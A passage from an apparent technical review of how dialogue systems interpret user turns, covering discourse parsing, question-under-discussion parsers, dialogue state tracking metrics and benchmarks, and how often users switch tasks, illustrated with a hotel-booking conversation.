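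The fine-tuned parsers also relied little on what people had said. When Tomisaki and colleagues gave the English parser the correct relations between earlier units, it scored 0.81. Its score fell to 0.75 when they hid the words of those units but kept the relations, and to 0.38 when they kept the words but removed the relations. A parser that recognises a typical pattern of moves may therefore label a correction properly without using the words that the user is correcting, but an assistant needs those words to update the task.

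However, the current message could matter a great deal. When Tomisaki and colleagues removed the word *demo* ("but") from the Japanese conversations, the F1 score for contrast dropped from 0.73 to 0.11. A parser that had learned to rely only on "but" would probably miss the contrast in "It's cheap. It's dated, though."

*DiscoTrack* (Bu, Levine and Zeldes, 2025) tested a simpler task, in which the model is given two passages and only has to choose which of 17 relations connects them. Across 12 languages, GPT-5 was right 48.0 per cent of the time without examples and 38.4 per cent with them. Two people who tried 30 English examples of each task in *DiscoTrack* did better than every model on every task, though they also made mistakes.

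GPT-5 often confused elaboration, which adds detail to an earlier point, with conjunction, which makes a further point. An assistant has to make a similar distinction between "I need a room with a desk", which adjusts the hotel search, and "I need a hire car", which may open another task. The test material is mostly documents, though, so the error rate could be quite different in conversations with an assistant.

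### A test with real users

Atwell, Inan and colleagues (2024) used these ideas in a voice assistant that guided people through recipes and household projects. They describe it in *Combining Discourse Coherence with LLMs for More Robust and Equitable Task-Oriented Dialogue*. Thousands of people used the assistant over six months in 2023, as part of an Amazon competition.

The researchers drew SDRT graphs of some early conversations by hand and noticed that successful ones went through four stages (opening, search results, the task and its completion). They then wrote rules that limited a message's possible meanings to those that fit the current stage. For example, after the assistant has read out a step, "I did it" should connect to that step, so the assistant moves on to the next one. An earlier version, which ignored the context, could interpret "next" but not "I did it".

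They compared the two versions on a sample of real messages:

| What the user wants | Precision without context | Precision with context | Recall without context | Recall with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To search | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| To select a result | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| To ask a question | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| To move between steps | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

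With context, the assistant found far more of what users wanted, but only 30 per cent of the messages it labelled as questions were questions. The sample contained equal numbers of positive and negative predictions, so these figures may not match its performance in ordinary use.

The average user rating rose from 2.8 to 3.5 out of 5 during the six months, but the researchers also redesigned the screen and reworded the assistant's replies, and the mix of users changed. To separate some of these influences, they analysed 569 rated conversations from the last month, after they had stopped making changes. Conversations in which the assistant asked a question scored more than half a point higher, after allowing for factors such as whether the user finished the task. The paper calls this effect significant but prints *p* > 0.1, which would normally mean it wasn't. Having to repeat a question was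 associated with lower ratings.

Atwell and colleagues also report that their method reduced misunderstandings of African-American Vernacular English from 93 to 57 per cent, but this figure comes from a test of one word, "wanna". The original version recognised what users wanted every time they said "want to" but only 7 per cent of the time when they said "wanna". Using context raised recognition of "wanna" to 43 per cent.

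While talking to users, the assistant relied on handwritten rules, including ones based on keywords and the stage of the conversation, and didn't build an SDRT graph. The study therefore supports using context to interpret a message, but it doesn't test whether labelling coherence relations would have helped.

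## Can language models tell which question a turn addresses?

An assistant that follows the QUD procedure must identify which question a message addresses before it can work out what the message does to a task, but users rarely state that question. Researchers have tested whether programs can recover unstated questions, but mostly in news articles rather than conversations.

### Finding the question behind a sentence

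A QUD parser is a program that takes a sentence and identifies the question it answers. It has to find the earlier sentence that prompts the question, called the anchor, and then write the question. People usually judge the result by whether the anchor would prompt that question and whether the later sentence answers it. In one news article, the anchor is a sentence reporting that a route out of Sarajevo is about to open. The question is "Why can they open a route?", and a later sentence answers it by crediting a ceasefire agreement. In the hotel conversation, the anchor for "Is breakfast included?" is the assistant's suggestion of a hotel.

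*Discourse Comprehension* (Ko, Dalton and colleagues, 2021) describes DCQA, the collection that supplied the first parser's training data. Annotators read the beginnings of 606 news articles and, for each sentence after the first, chose an anchor and wrote a question, producing 22,394 questions. The answer came immediately after its anchor in 48.8 per cent of cases and at least five sentences later in 27.0 per cent. An assistant may also have to look further back than its own last message, as with turn 3.

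Ko, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Discourse Analysis via Questions and Answers*, built the parser from three models. The first predicts the anchor, the second (GPT-2) writes ten possible questions, and the third picks the one that best fits the anchor and the answer. GPT-2 tended to copy details from the answer into the question, so the researchers replaced names in the answer with general labels before giving it to GPT-2. Three judges rated 380 questions, and 71.5 per cent of their ratings were fully favourable. This fell to 66.7 per cent without the third model, and to 54.8 per cent when the researchers also left the names in. For questions that all three judges found acceptable, they rated the sentence as clearly answering the question 78.8 per cent of the time.

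Wu, Mangla and colleagues (2023), in *QUDEVAL*, compared this parser with three general-purpose models and with the questions people had written for DCQA. Linguistics students first removed badly formed questions, then judged the rest on three criteria. These are the percentages that fully met each one:

| Who wrote the question | The sentence answers it directly | It uses no new ideas | It fits the anchor |
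|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 parser | 52.5 | 75.6 | 70.1 |
| Alpaca | 43.2 | 61.2 | 46.3 |
| ChatGPT | 82.4 | 64.9 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90.6 | 61.8 | 54.1 |
| People | 71.4 | 85.7 | 80.3 |

GPT-4 did best on the first criterion partly because about a third of its questions (34.3 per cent) contained an idea that first appears in the answer. For example, readers who have only learned that a report exists have no reason to ask "What is missing in the report?"

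An assistant could make the same mistake with turn 4, "That one looks a bit dated." The question "What is wrong with the hotel's dated decor?" fits the message very well, but only because it repeats it, so it doesn't help the assistant decide whether the user wants another hotel. This is a measurable form of the objection that theorists can invent whichever question suits their interpretation.

*QUDSELECT* (Suvarna, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later parser in which a single model proposes several pairs of anchors and questions, and simple scoring rules choose the best pair. Judges found that 77.6 per cent of its questions used no new ideas, compared with 53.8 per cent for the 2022 parser. But the 2022 parser had scored 75.6 per cent on the same criterion in *QUDEVAL*, which used different judges and a different sample of questions, so scores from separate studies are hard to compare.

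Both parsers treat each question separately and don't show which ones are subquestions of others. According to Fu, nobody had built a full parser for trees of questions and subquestions by early 2025.

These parsers use models that are now several generations old. Wu, Rudman and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal QUD*, tested a newer model, Qwen 3.5, on figures from scientific papers. They wanted it to generate questions that a figure raises and the text then answers, but it mostly generated questions that the figure itself answered. An assistant with this weakness might treat a question as open when the answer is already on the user's screen.

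### How far people agree

A program's question is hard to mark right or wrong because people choose different questions themselves. Ko and colleagues compared 261 pairs of questions that different DCQA annotators had written for the same sentence. Their experts rated 41.8 per cent of the pairs as highly similar and 40.7 per cent as different in meaning. Even when two questions received the highest similarity rating, the annotators had chosen the same anchor only 69.8 per cent of the time. The 2022 parser chose the same anchor as a human annotator in 46.8 per cent of cases, as often as two annotators matched each other.

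People also disagree when they judge existing questions. Many of these studies measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but can also handle more than two judges and ordered ratings. Alpha was about 0.37 for whether the 2022 parser's questions were acceptable, and between 0.48 and 0.56 for the four criteria in *QUDEVAL*. The *QUDEVAL* annotators discussed many of their disagreements and found that nearly all were borderline cases or real differences in how they understood the article.

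Some disagreement comes from how strictly people apply the criteria. In the study of scientific figures, two of the authors judged whether a figure and its caption were enough to answer each of 40 questions. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.35, and it rose to 0.90 after they discussed the guidelines and one of them revised the ratings. Because the revised ratings were for the same questions, the increase doesn't show that the two would agree as closely on new ones.

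An assistant can tolerate some of this disagreement. "Will this hotel do?" and "Do you want to book this one?" are different questions, but a user who answers no to either probably wants to see another hotel. The difference is more serious if turn 4 is read as answering "What is this hotel like?", because the same words then become a comment. The studies measure whether questions are similar or well formed, not how often a wrong question would lead an assistant to do the wrong thing.

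### Main points and side remarks

A model may be sensitive to the question under discussion without being able to write it down. Kim and Misra (2025), in *Hey, wait a minute*, tested whether models prefer to respond to the at-issue part of a sentence. One of their examples is "The librarian, who likes pasta, is famous!" The librarian's fame is at issue, while the pasta is a side remark. Their method has four steps:

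1. Divide the sentence into "The librarian likes pasta" and "The librarian is famous."
2. Have the model generate replies to each short sentence separately, and keep the ten most probable replies to each.
3. Put the original sentence back together.
4. Compare how probable the model finds each reply as a response to the full sentence.

The score for a reply *r* to the full sentence *U* is

s(*r*) = log p(*r* | *U*) / |*r*|

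where |*r*| is the reply's length in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. Dividing by length stops long replies from losing just because they contain more tokens. Ten replies about fame and ten about pasta make 100 pairs. If the reply about fame scores higher in 70 of them, the model's preference for at-issue content is 0.70, while 0.50 would mean no preference.

To check whether the models simply prefer whatever came last, Kim and Misra also used sentences like "The librarian likes pasta and is famous", in which both parts are at issue. They tested 300 items on ten models: Llama-3-8B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, each with and without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions). The models preferred the last part more strongly when the first part was a side remark, so position can't explain the whole effect. Instruction tuning strengthened this preference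 for at-issue content, but model size made no notable difference.

In a second experiment, the replies began with either "No, that's not true!" or "Hey, wait a minute". People often use the second phrase to respond to a side remark. This phrase weakened the models' preference for at-issue content, but they still preferred the main point, whereas people can switch to the side remark. Instruction tuning didn't make the models respond more strongly to the phrase.

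These results suggest that when the user says their vegetarian husband wants a balcony, a model would usually reply about the balcony. They don't show whether it would remember his diet later. The experiments also used single sentences with side remarks between commas, whereas turn 4 has no such remark.

### Predicting which question comes next

Before the user replies, an assistant could also list the questions that its own message raises. Linguists call these potential questions. Wu, Mangla and colleagues (2024), in *Which questions should I answer?*, collected such questions for news articles and TED talks, most of them written by language models. Linguistics students rated each question's salience, meaning how much an answer would help a reader understand the text. For 311 questions, they also rated how fully the rest of the text answered them. The rank correlation between the two ratings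 was 0.59 for news and 0.74 for talks, where 1 means that both ratings put the questions in the same order and 0 means that the ratings were unrelated.

Decker, Amblard and Breitholtz (2026), in *Do we need to answer that question?*, repeated the study with 60 recorded conversations from the British National Corpus, including casual chats, interviews, meetings and broadcasts. For every second utterance from the fourth onwards, they gave the model Mistral-7B the conversation up to that point and asked for three questions that a curious participant might have about that utterance. This produced 7,124 questions.

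Two people rated each question. For salience, they saw only the conversation up to that point and used a scale from 0 to 8, with separate scores for special cases such as questions whose answers the speakers clearly already knew. They then saw the whole conversation and gave 0 if nobody answered the question, 1 for a partial answer and 2 for a full one. These are the average answer scores at four levels of salience:

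| Salience rating | First annotator | Second annotator | Both gave this rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related, but an answer isn't useful | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Relevant, but not essential | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Relevant and somewhat useful | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Must be answered | 1.03 | 0.87 | 1.41 |

The speakers were more likely to answer the most salient questions, but they left most questions unanswered. The average answer score was 0.38 out of 2, ranging from 0.20 in casual conversations among more than four people to 0.52 in radio discussions between two. The correlation between salience and answers was between 0.19 and 0.24, far lower than for news and talks. The weaker correlation is plausible because a single author can plan which questions to answer, while anyone in a conversation can change the subject.

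The annotators often disagreed about salience (kappa 0.36), more than they did about whether the speakers had answered a question (0.53). They were outsiders reading transcripts from the early 1990s, so they often didn't know what the speakers could see or already knew about each other. But an assistant takes part in the conversation and has a record of the task. Its users may also be more predictable than people who are just chatting, though Decker and colleagues didn't study conversations with assistants.

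For now, an assistant should give its predictions little weight. A list of likely questions can help it interpret an ambiguous reply, but shouldn't override what the user clearly says.

### From questions to tasks

None of these experiments tests whether a model can tell if a user has opened a task, adjusted it or only commented. Identifying the question a turn addresses wouldn't be enough to distinguish these. "It's two nights, right?" and "Make it three nights" both concern the length of the stay, but only the second changes the booking.

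Researchers could test this directly by asking a model to list the open questions before it sees each turn, then label the turn's effect on the task. They could compare these labels with the ones the same model gives without the list. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv, covering papers from 2024 onwards, found no study that uses QUDs to classify users' turns in this way, although one may have appeared elsewhere.

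*Collaborative and Proactive Management of Task-Oriented Conversations* (Saedi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) was the closest match. It describes a dialogue system built around an information state, as in GoDiS. A language model interprets the user's messages, and the system chooses its next step from the current state of the conversation, for example when the user has rejected an option. The system reached the maximum scores for task completion on test conversations from MultiWOZ, but these scores don't show whether it interpreted each turn correctly. Every conversation also stayed within one domain, such as hotels or trains, so the test couldn't show whether the system would recognise a user moving from a hotel search to a train journey.

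## How does dialogue state tracking record what a user wants?

In dialogue state tracking, a booking system keeps a kind of form, with blanks for details such as the city and the number of nights, and updates it after every message from the user. The form as filled in so far is called the belief state, and it is the system's best estimate of what the user wants. Developers of booking systems have mostly tracked what users want this way, without working out which question each turn addresses.

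### Filling in the form

Every entry has a domain, a slot and a value. In "hotel, city, Lisbon", the domain is the service (hotels), the slot is the detail (city) and the value is what the user wants (Lisbon). Kim, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Dialogue State Tracking by Selectively Overwriting Memory*, treat each pairing of a domain with a detail as one slot. The state after turn *t* is then a fixed list of *J* slots with their current values:

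Bₜ = {(S¹, V¹ₜ), (S², V²ₜ), …, (Sᴶ, Vᴶₜ)}

A slot that the user hasn't mentioned has the value "null". If the user says that any price will do, the price slot has the value "don't care", so the assistant doesn't ask about the price.

A schema lists the domains and slots. It mirrors the database behind the system, as the survey *Do you follow me?* (2022) explains, so it covers what the system can search for rather than everything a user might want.

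At each turn, Kim and colleagues' tracker chooses one of four operations for every slot: keep the value, delete it, set it to "don't care" or write a new one. Writing a new value adds a requirement if the slot was empty and overwrites one if it wasn't. With a simple schema for hotels and trains, the hotel conversation gives these updates:

| Turn | Operation | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Find me a hotel in Lisbon…" | Add | City = Lisbon, check-in = 12 May, nights = 2, maximum price = 150 euros |
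| 2. "Is breakfast included?" | Keep | Nothing |
| 3. "Actually, make it three nights." | Overwrite | Nights = 3 |
| 4. "That one looks a bit dated." | Keep | Nothing |
| 5. "What does the train to Porto cost?" | Add | Train destination = Porto |
| 6. "Maybe Sintra instead? No, keep Lisbon." | Keep | Nothing |

None of these turns calls for a deletion, but "Forget the price limit" would.

The design of the form can settle a detail the user left open, as in turn 3. Changing the number of nights leaves the check-in date at 12 May, so the system will look for a room until the 15th. If the form had a check-out date instead of a number of nights, the tracker would have to either make the check-in date earlier or make the check-out date later.

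A comment should leave the form unchanged, but turn 5 adds an entry even if the user is only curious, because the system needs the destination to look up the fare. The entry doesn't show whether the user plans to travel. Turn 2 is less likely to cause a wrong entry, partly because this schema has no slot for breakfast. The hotel slots in MultiWOZ include parking and internet access, so a tracker could wrongly record parking as a requirement when a user asks "Does it have parking?"

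Developers can train a tracker to leave the state unchanged when no update is needed. In *Call, Reward, Repeat* (Ionov, Marshalova and Malykh, 2026), a language model updates the state only by calling a function. During training, the model earns a reward of 1 for correctly making no call and −1 for making a needless call or missing a necessary one. When it makes a necessary call, the reward depends on how well the details match. Needless and missed calls receive the same penalty, although the harm they do in practice can differ widely.

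In *ReacTOD* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the model first identifies the user's intent, and it fills no slots if the message is only an acknowledgement. But when a user answers "Yes" to "How about the Hilton?", the tracker has to record the hotel's name. It therefore also reads the assistant's previous message, which contains the name.

### Joint goal accuracy

Researchers usually score a tracker by its joint goal accuracy, the share of turns on which every slot is right:

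joint goal accuracy = turns with a completely correct state / all turns

One wrong slot makes the whole turn wrong, so the score drops quickly as the form gets longer. Suppose a tracker gets each slot right 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it gets every slot right is 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82 for a form with ten slots, and 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55 for one with 30, the number Kim and colleagues use for MultiWOZ. Real errors aren't independent, and slots that the user never mentions are easy to get right, so these figures are only a rough guide to what a score means.

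*Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2026) also reports slot accuracy, the share of individual slots that are right. A useless tracker can score well on this measure. If turn 1 fills four slots out of 30, a tracker that records nothing still gets the other 26 right, or 87 per cent.

Joint goal accuracy can also count one mistake several times. Suppose a tracker misses the change in turn 3 and makes no other error. The number of nights is then wrong on turns 3, 4, 5 and 6, so the tracker scores 2/6, or 33 per cent. A second tracker gets everything right until turn 6, when it wrongly moves the search to Sintra. It scores 5/6, or 83 per cent. Each tracker made one mistake, and the second tracker's mistake is arguably worse.

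Some trackers rebuild the whole state from the conversation at every turn, which lets them recover from an early error. Coca, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *PyTOD*, argue that joint goal accuracy overrates these trackers. The test conversations are recordings, so a tracker's error doesn't change the later turns, whereas with a real user the assistant would already have acted on it. Coca and colleagues propose a stricter score that counts a turn as correct only if the state was also correct at every earlier turn of the same task. Under this rule, the score of their own tracker, which updates the existing state instead of rebuilding it, drops from 82.2 to 78.4 per cent. The score of a similar-sized tracker that rebuilds the state drops from 76.5 to 67.7 per cent.

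Neither score separates updates that the tracker missed from updates that it should not have made. Developers need to know which kind of error their tracker makes, and could find out by separately scoring the turns where the state should not change. *SAGE* (2026) describes an evaluation that examines how the state changes at each turn. In its opening example, the assistant replies fluently and on topic, but records a value the user never gave and loses one the user had just given. A language model that judges only the transcript finds the turn acceptable, while a check of the state catches both errors.

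### The test conversations

MultiWOZ has been the main test of dialogue state tracking since 2018. It contains about 10,000 written conversations in which one person plays a tourist and another plays the assistant. The conversations cover seven domains, though most researchers use only five: restaurants, hotels, attractions, trains and taxis. The original annotations contained many errors. Version 2.1 fixed some, 2.2 fixed more and added a formal schema, 2.3 marked which expressions refer to the same thing, and 2.4 corrected the test set.

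Ionov and colleagues' best model scored 46.5 per cent on version 2.1 and 52.0 per cent on version 2.4. Some of the tracker's apparent errors on the older version are evidently errors in the dataset's answers.

The Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset (SGD) tests whether a tracker can handle new services, meaning ones that weren't in its training data. Each service comes with a written description of its slots, and two services may use different names for the same detail. Coca and colleagues count 16,142 training conversations and 4,201 test conversations, and 77 per cent of the test conversations involve a new service. Their best tracker scored 92.1 per cent on services it was trained on and 78.9 per cent on new ones.

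### From trained trackers to prompted models

Early trackers gave a score to every possible value in a fixed list and chose the highest. MultiWOZ 2.1 has 4,510 possible pairs of slot and value, and a tracker of this kind can never record a hotel that is missing from the list. Later trackers write out the value and can copy words from the conversation. In Kim and colleagues' tracker, the probability of writing a word *w* is

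P(*w*) = αG(*w*) + (1 − α)C(*w*)

where G(*w*) is the probability of generating the word from the model's vocabulary, C(*w*) is the probability of copying it from the input, and α is a weight between 0 and 1 that the model works out for each word. Suppose "Sintra" was rare in the training data, so G is only 0.01, but the user has just typed it and C is 0.90. If α is 0.2, the probability is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.90 ≈ 0.72.

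Copying helps a tracker write "Sintra" but doesn't show whether the user wants to go there. The tracker has to work that out earlier, when it chooses an operation for each slot. Kim and colleagues found that choosing these operations better could raise accuracy significantly, so much of the difficulty was in deciding whether a requirement had changed.

Deciding which slots a turn concerns requires context from the rest of the conversation. Zhu, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, trained a model to make this decision. The model was right 50.1 per cent of the time when it saw only the current turn, 69.2 per cent with the two previous turns as well, and 72.2 per cent with the whole conversation.

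Large language models can track a state without any special training if the prompt describes the slots. In 2024, the best such result on MultiWOZ 2.1 was 38.7 per cent, with GPT-4, compared with the 53.0 per cent that Kim and colleagues had achieved in 2019 by training a much smaller model. Lin and colleagues improved on prompting alone by having fixed rules check the model's answers. For example, the schema allows only the centre and the four compass directions as the part of town. If the model enters "Cambridge", the system returns an error message and the model tries again, for up to six rounds.

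The small model Qwen3-8B gave answers that broke the rules on 9.3 per cent of turns, and it then produced a valid answer on 93.1 per cent of those. But a valid answer can still be wrong. "Two" and "three" are both acceptable numbers of nights, so these rules wouldn't detect that a tracker had missed turn 3.

*PyTOD* makes some use of open questions. If the assistant has asked for a destination and a date but the tracker has recorded only the destination, the system asks a model the missing question ("date of departure flight?") and searches the conversation for the answer. This raised the larger tracker's joint goal accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. The method recovers answers to questions the assistant has explicitly asked, which is much easier than identifying a question that has not been stated.

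These are some of the strongest recent results, with the 2019 tracker for comparison. All the figures are joint goal accuracy in per cent:

| Tracker | Method | MultiWOZ (version) | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2019 | Trained on MultiWOZ | 53.0 (2.1) | Not reported |
| Coca and colleagues, 2025 | Trained on SGD | Not reported | 82.2 |
| Ionov and colleagues, 2026 | Trained on other collections | 52.0 (2.4) | Not reported |
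| Lin and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, prompted | 61.3 (2.1) | 80.7 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | Trained models choose slots, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fills them in | 65.2 (2.2) | Not reported |

An older tracker, LDST, reportedly scored 84.5 per cent on SGD, but its developers used their own scoring program and more varied training prompts. Zhu and colleagues also tested language models working alone, and the best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored only 38.4 per cent. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.7 per cent in Lin and colleagues' tests, even without the repeated checks. Prompted models have therefore closed most of the gap, although the two studies used different prompts and versions of MultiWOZ.

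The SGD scores also come from different tasks. Lin and colleagues' tracker had to identify which service each turn concerned, while Coca and colleagues' tracker was given the service. Coca and colleagues' test is therefore little evidence of whether their tracker would notice that a user had moved from hotels to trains.

Lin and colleagues re-ran an earlier prompting method whose most common error was to record details the assistant had mentioned, such as a price or a venue, as if the user had asked for them. An assistant with this fault might describe a hotel's roof terrace and then search only for hotels with roof terraces. The method scored 45.2 per cent in their test, although its developers had reported 88.7 per cent with a different model.

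Trackers also lose requirements when one task leads to another. For one car-hire service in SGD, *PyTOD* got the search for available cars right 90 per cent of the time but the reservation that followed only 26 per cent of the time, often because it failed to carry details over from the search. However, Coca and colleagues attributed 26 per cent of the 173 errors they examined to mistakes in the annotations rather than the tracker. Those errors came from seven services, most of which the tracker had handled badly.

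### Other speakers, corrections and calculations

MultiWOZ users mostly work through a goal that the researchers gave them, and each conversation has only one user. *Beyond Single-User Dialogue* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) added a second user. At each turn, a language model chose a suitable kind of speech act for the second user, such as a statement, a request, a promise or thanks, and wrote a remark to match. A check was meant to ensure that the remark didn't change the correct state, so a good tracker should have scored the same with or without the second user.

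All five models that Song and colleagues tested did worse. GPT-4o's joint goal accuracy, averaged over the five domains, fell 3.5 percentage points from 57.8 percent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell 3.3 points from 62.1 percent. The largest drop was 7.1 points, for GPT-4o in the train domain. The models sometimes took values from the second user's remarks.

This is one of the few tests of whether trackers can ignore what should have no effect. But a program wrote the remarks, and the second user never disagrees with the first about where to go. If two people planning the trip to Lisbon argued about the price limit, the assistant would also have to decide whose view counts.

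Chen and Huang (2025), in *Exploring Conversational Adaptability*, tested corrections. They took 8,001 conversations from MultiWOZ and repeated one of the user's messages with a different value, as when someone asks for a college to visit and then says they meant a park. At the end, the user asks the model what kind of attraction they are interested in. An explicit correction rejects the old value ("Should have been park, not college"), while an implicit one only gives the new value ("In fact, park"). These are the percentages of conversations in which GPT-3.5 gave the new value, taking the majority answer from five runs:

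| Correction | User repeats the whole request | User gives only the new value |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit | 72.6 | 50.5 |
| Explicit | 80.1 | 76.9 |

Short, implicit corrections, such as "Actually, make it three nights", were by far the hardest. GPT-4 did slightly worse than GPT-3.5 on full-length corrections, scoring 66.5 per cent on implicit ones and 76.0 per cent on explicit ones. Both models are now old, so the comparison between kinds of correction is more useful than the scores.

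However, Chen and Huang changed two things at once. In the explicit version, the assistant also replied that it had updated its memory, so part of the improvement may come from this confirmation. An assistant can give the same confirmation even when the user's correction is brief.

A correct record doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) wrote a test called BOULDER with eight kinds of travel problem, such as adding up ticket prices or finding the shortest walk between several sights. They gave eight models 800 problems, each both on its own and as the user's latest question in a conversation with a travel assistant. In the conversation, the model had the same data from earlier searches.

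Most models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 on the problems alone, and substantially lower in conversation. In one example, a user asks for the last train arriving before sunset, which the prompt gives as 19:57, but the model recommends a train that arrives at 21:27. In conversation, models often gave an answer first and justified it afterwards, while on the problems alone they usually worked through the steps.

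Kartáč and colleagues then changed one feature at a time. Spreading an isolated problem over several turns lowered the scores, and merging the user's requests in a conversation into one message raised them. Removing the search tools often helped too. Telling models to act as a travel assistant made about half of them worse, even on isolated problems. The models didn't use a separate reasoning stage before replying. Adding one might narrow the gap but would make the assistant slower.

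BOULDER suggests that an assistant could use a belief state to collect the requirements from a conversation, then pass them to a model as a single, self-contained problem. It doesn't test state tracking directly, though, since the models have to calculate and compare as well as remember.

### What the form leaves out

A general-purpose assistant receives requests that no schema lists. If the user in Lisbon asked for help with a wedding speech, a form for hotels and trains would have no field for it. The tracker would make no update, just as it would for a comment. Unless the form covers everything the user might ask for, an unchanged form therefore doesn't show that the user has made a comment. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their tracker may do worse when the schema is incomplete, and that it isn't suited to truly open-ended conversation.

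The form also has no place for proposals. The hotel the assistant suggests before turn 2 doesn't enter the state until the user accepts it. Turn 4 therefore leaves the state unchanged even if the user means to reject the hotel, and nothing in the record stops the assistant from suggesting it again.

In turn 6, the form correctly keeps Lisbon as the city, but it doesn't show that the user considered and rejected Sintra. This could matter when the user moves to another service. The tracker in *A Fast and Robust BERT-based Dialogue State Tracker for Schema-Guided Dialogue Dataset* (2020) copies details from one service to the next, and if it finds several values, it takes the most recent. If the user had written "Maybe Sintra instead? No, forget it" and then asked for a restaurant, a tracker that followed this rule but missed the rejection could look for one in Sintra.

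*PyTOD* writes the state as a short computer program, which can record somewhat more than a form. Besides setting values, the program can mark the assistant's suggestion as declined, or suspend a task and resume it later. In one example, the assistant offers to book a table and the user replies, "Maybe later. Weather tomorrow?" The program suspends the booking, checks the weather, and resumes the booking with the restaurant's name filled in. If the user says something outside the system's scope, the program carries the current state forward unchanged.

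Remarks such as "I'm going for my sister's wedding" are harder to fit into a fixed structure, though they may be useful later. *Keep Me Updated! Memory Management in Long-term Conversations* (2022) describes a memory made of ordinary sentences instead of slots. The system compares each new sentence with those already in memory, and can add the new sentence, replace an old one with it, ignore it, or delete both the new sentence and the old one. Deleting both is useful when the new sentence shows that a temporary situation has ended, since neither is needed any longer.

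A memory of this kind could hold "The user thinks the suggested hotel looks dated" without specifying whether the user has rejected the hotel. But sentences are harder to check than slots. Two sentences can record the same requirement in different words, so researchers can't score them by looking for an exact match. An assistant also still has to turn the sentences into definite values before it can book a room.

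*ATOD* (Zhang, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) keeps a more structured record but organises it around goals. Its 1,000 artificial conversations contain several goals at once, some of which depend on others, and a system has to identify each goal and its current status. That would let an assistant record the Lisbon hotel goal as unfinished while it answers a question about the train. The test uses finished transcripts, so it measures how well a system tracks goals, not whether it would help a user achieve them.

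## How often do users switch tasks, and can the switch be detected?

Researchers estimate from logs of real conversations that users switch tasks in anywhere from about a sixth to more than half of their follow-up messages. The estimates vary partly because each study defines a new task differently.

### Two counts that disagree

WildChat contains over a million conversations with ChatGPT. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* uses GPT-4o to sort users' follow-up messages from WildChat into four types. *ThoughtTrace* describes 2,155 conversations with 20 models and uses GPT-5.4 to sort the messages. The last column excludes opening messages because a user can't switch tasks before starting one. All figures are percentages.

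| Collection | What the user's message does | Share of all user messages | Share of follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Opens the conversation | 27.1 | Not applicable |
| WildChat | Makes a new request | 40.4 | 55.4 |
| WildChat | Tries again, with feedback | 26.5 | 36.3 |
| WildChat | Tries again, without feedback | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| WildChat | Gives positive feedback | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| ThoughtTrace | Opens the conversation | 25.2 | Not applicable |
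| ThoughtTrace | Makes a completely new request | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| ThoughtTrace | Extends or builds on the prior task | 57.0 | 76.3 |
| ThoughtTrace | Retries or revises the prior task | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| ThoughtTrace | Asks for a new variation | 2.3 | 3.1 |

Conversation length can't explain the gap. Judging by the share of user messages that open a conversation, the average conversation has 3.7 user messages in the WildChat count and 4.0 in ThoughtTrace.

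The labels probably explain much of the difference. In the WildChat count, "new" includes a significantly different variation of the previous task. One user asked how to say "I am also a kid" in Viennese dialect and then asked for another sentence in the same dialect, which counted as a new request. ThoughtTrace reserves "completely new" for messages unrelated to what came before, so the second request would be a variation or an extension. The WildChat scheme also has no label for building on finished work.

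The two studies also differ in which earlier message they use for comparison. The WildChat prompt gives GPT-4o the message and the conversation's first request, while the ThoughtTrace prompt gives GPT-5.4 the message and the user's previous one. Suppose someone asks for a poem, then for the capital of Japan, then for that city's population. The user has switched tasks once, but both later messages are new requests when compared with the first. Neither prompt includes the assistant's replies, so the labelling model would have to classify "That one looks a bit dated" without the reply showing the hotel it refers to.

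ThoughtTrace's design also removed an obvious opportunity to switch tasks within a conversation, because it put each participant's two tasks into separate conversations. Its 1,058 participants each chose two tasks and had ten minutes for each. They could press a "New Chat" button at any time, but few seem to have done so, since two tasks each would already produce 2,116 conversations.

Both studies found less switching later in conversations. After the fifth turn, 83.15 per cent of WildChat messages were new attempts with feedback, and extensions became more common in ThoughtTrace as well. But users who want something else may start a new chat, leaving the long conversations to people who stayed with one task, so the pattern doesn't show that individual users become less likely to switch tasks as a conversation goes on.

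*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gives a figure in between, with new, self-contained requests making up 36.4 per cent of follow-ups in its sample of real conversations. Another 30.5 per cent referred back to an earlier exchange and gave concrete feedback. The remaining 33.1 per cent referred back without giving any, as in "And does George like it too?"

None of these schemes has a label for a question that doesn't change the task. "Is breakfast included?" would probably count as an extension in ThoughtTrace, along with messages that add requirements. The counts therefore can't show how many follow-ups are comments. Positive feedback is the only label that clearly describes a comment, and it is rare partly because satisfied users often leave without saying anything.

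### Pushback in coding sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. The September 2026 release contains more than 229,000 user prompts from developers who chose to publish their logs. In sessions with Claude Code, the most common of these agents, users pushed back in 45.7 per cent of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5 per cent.

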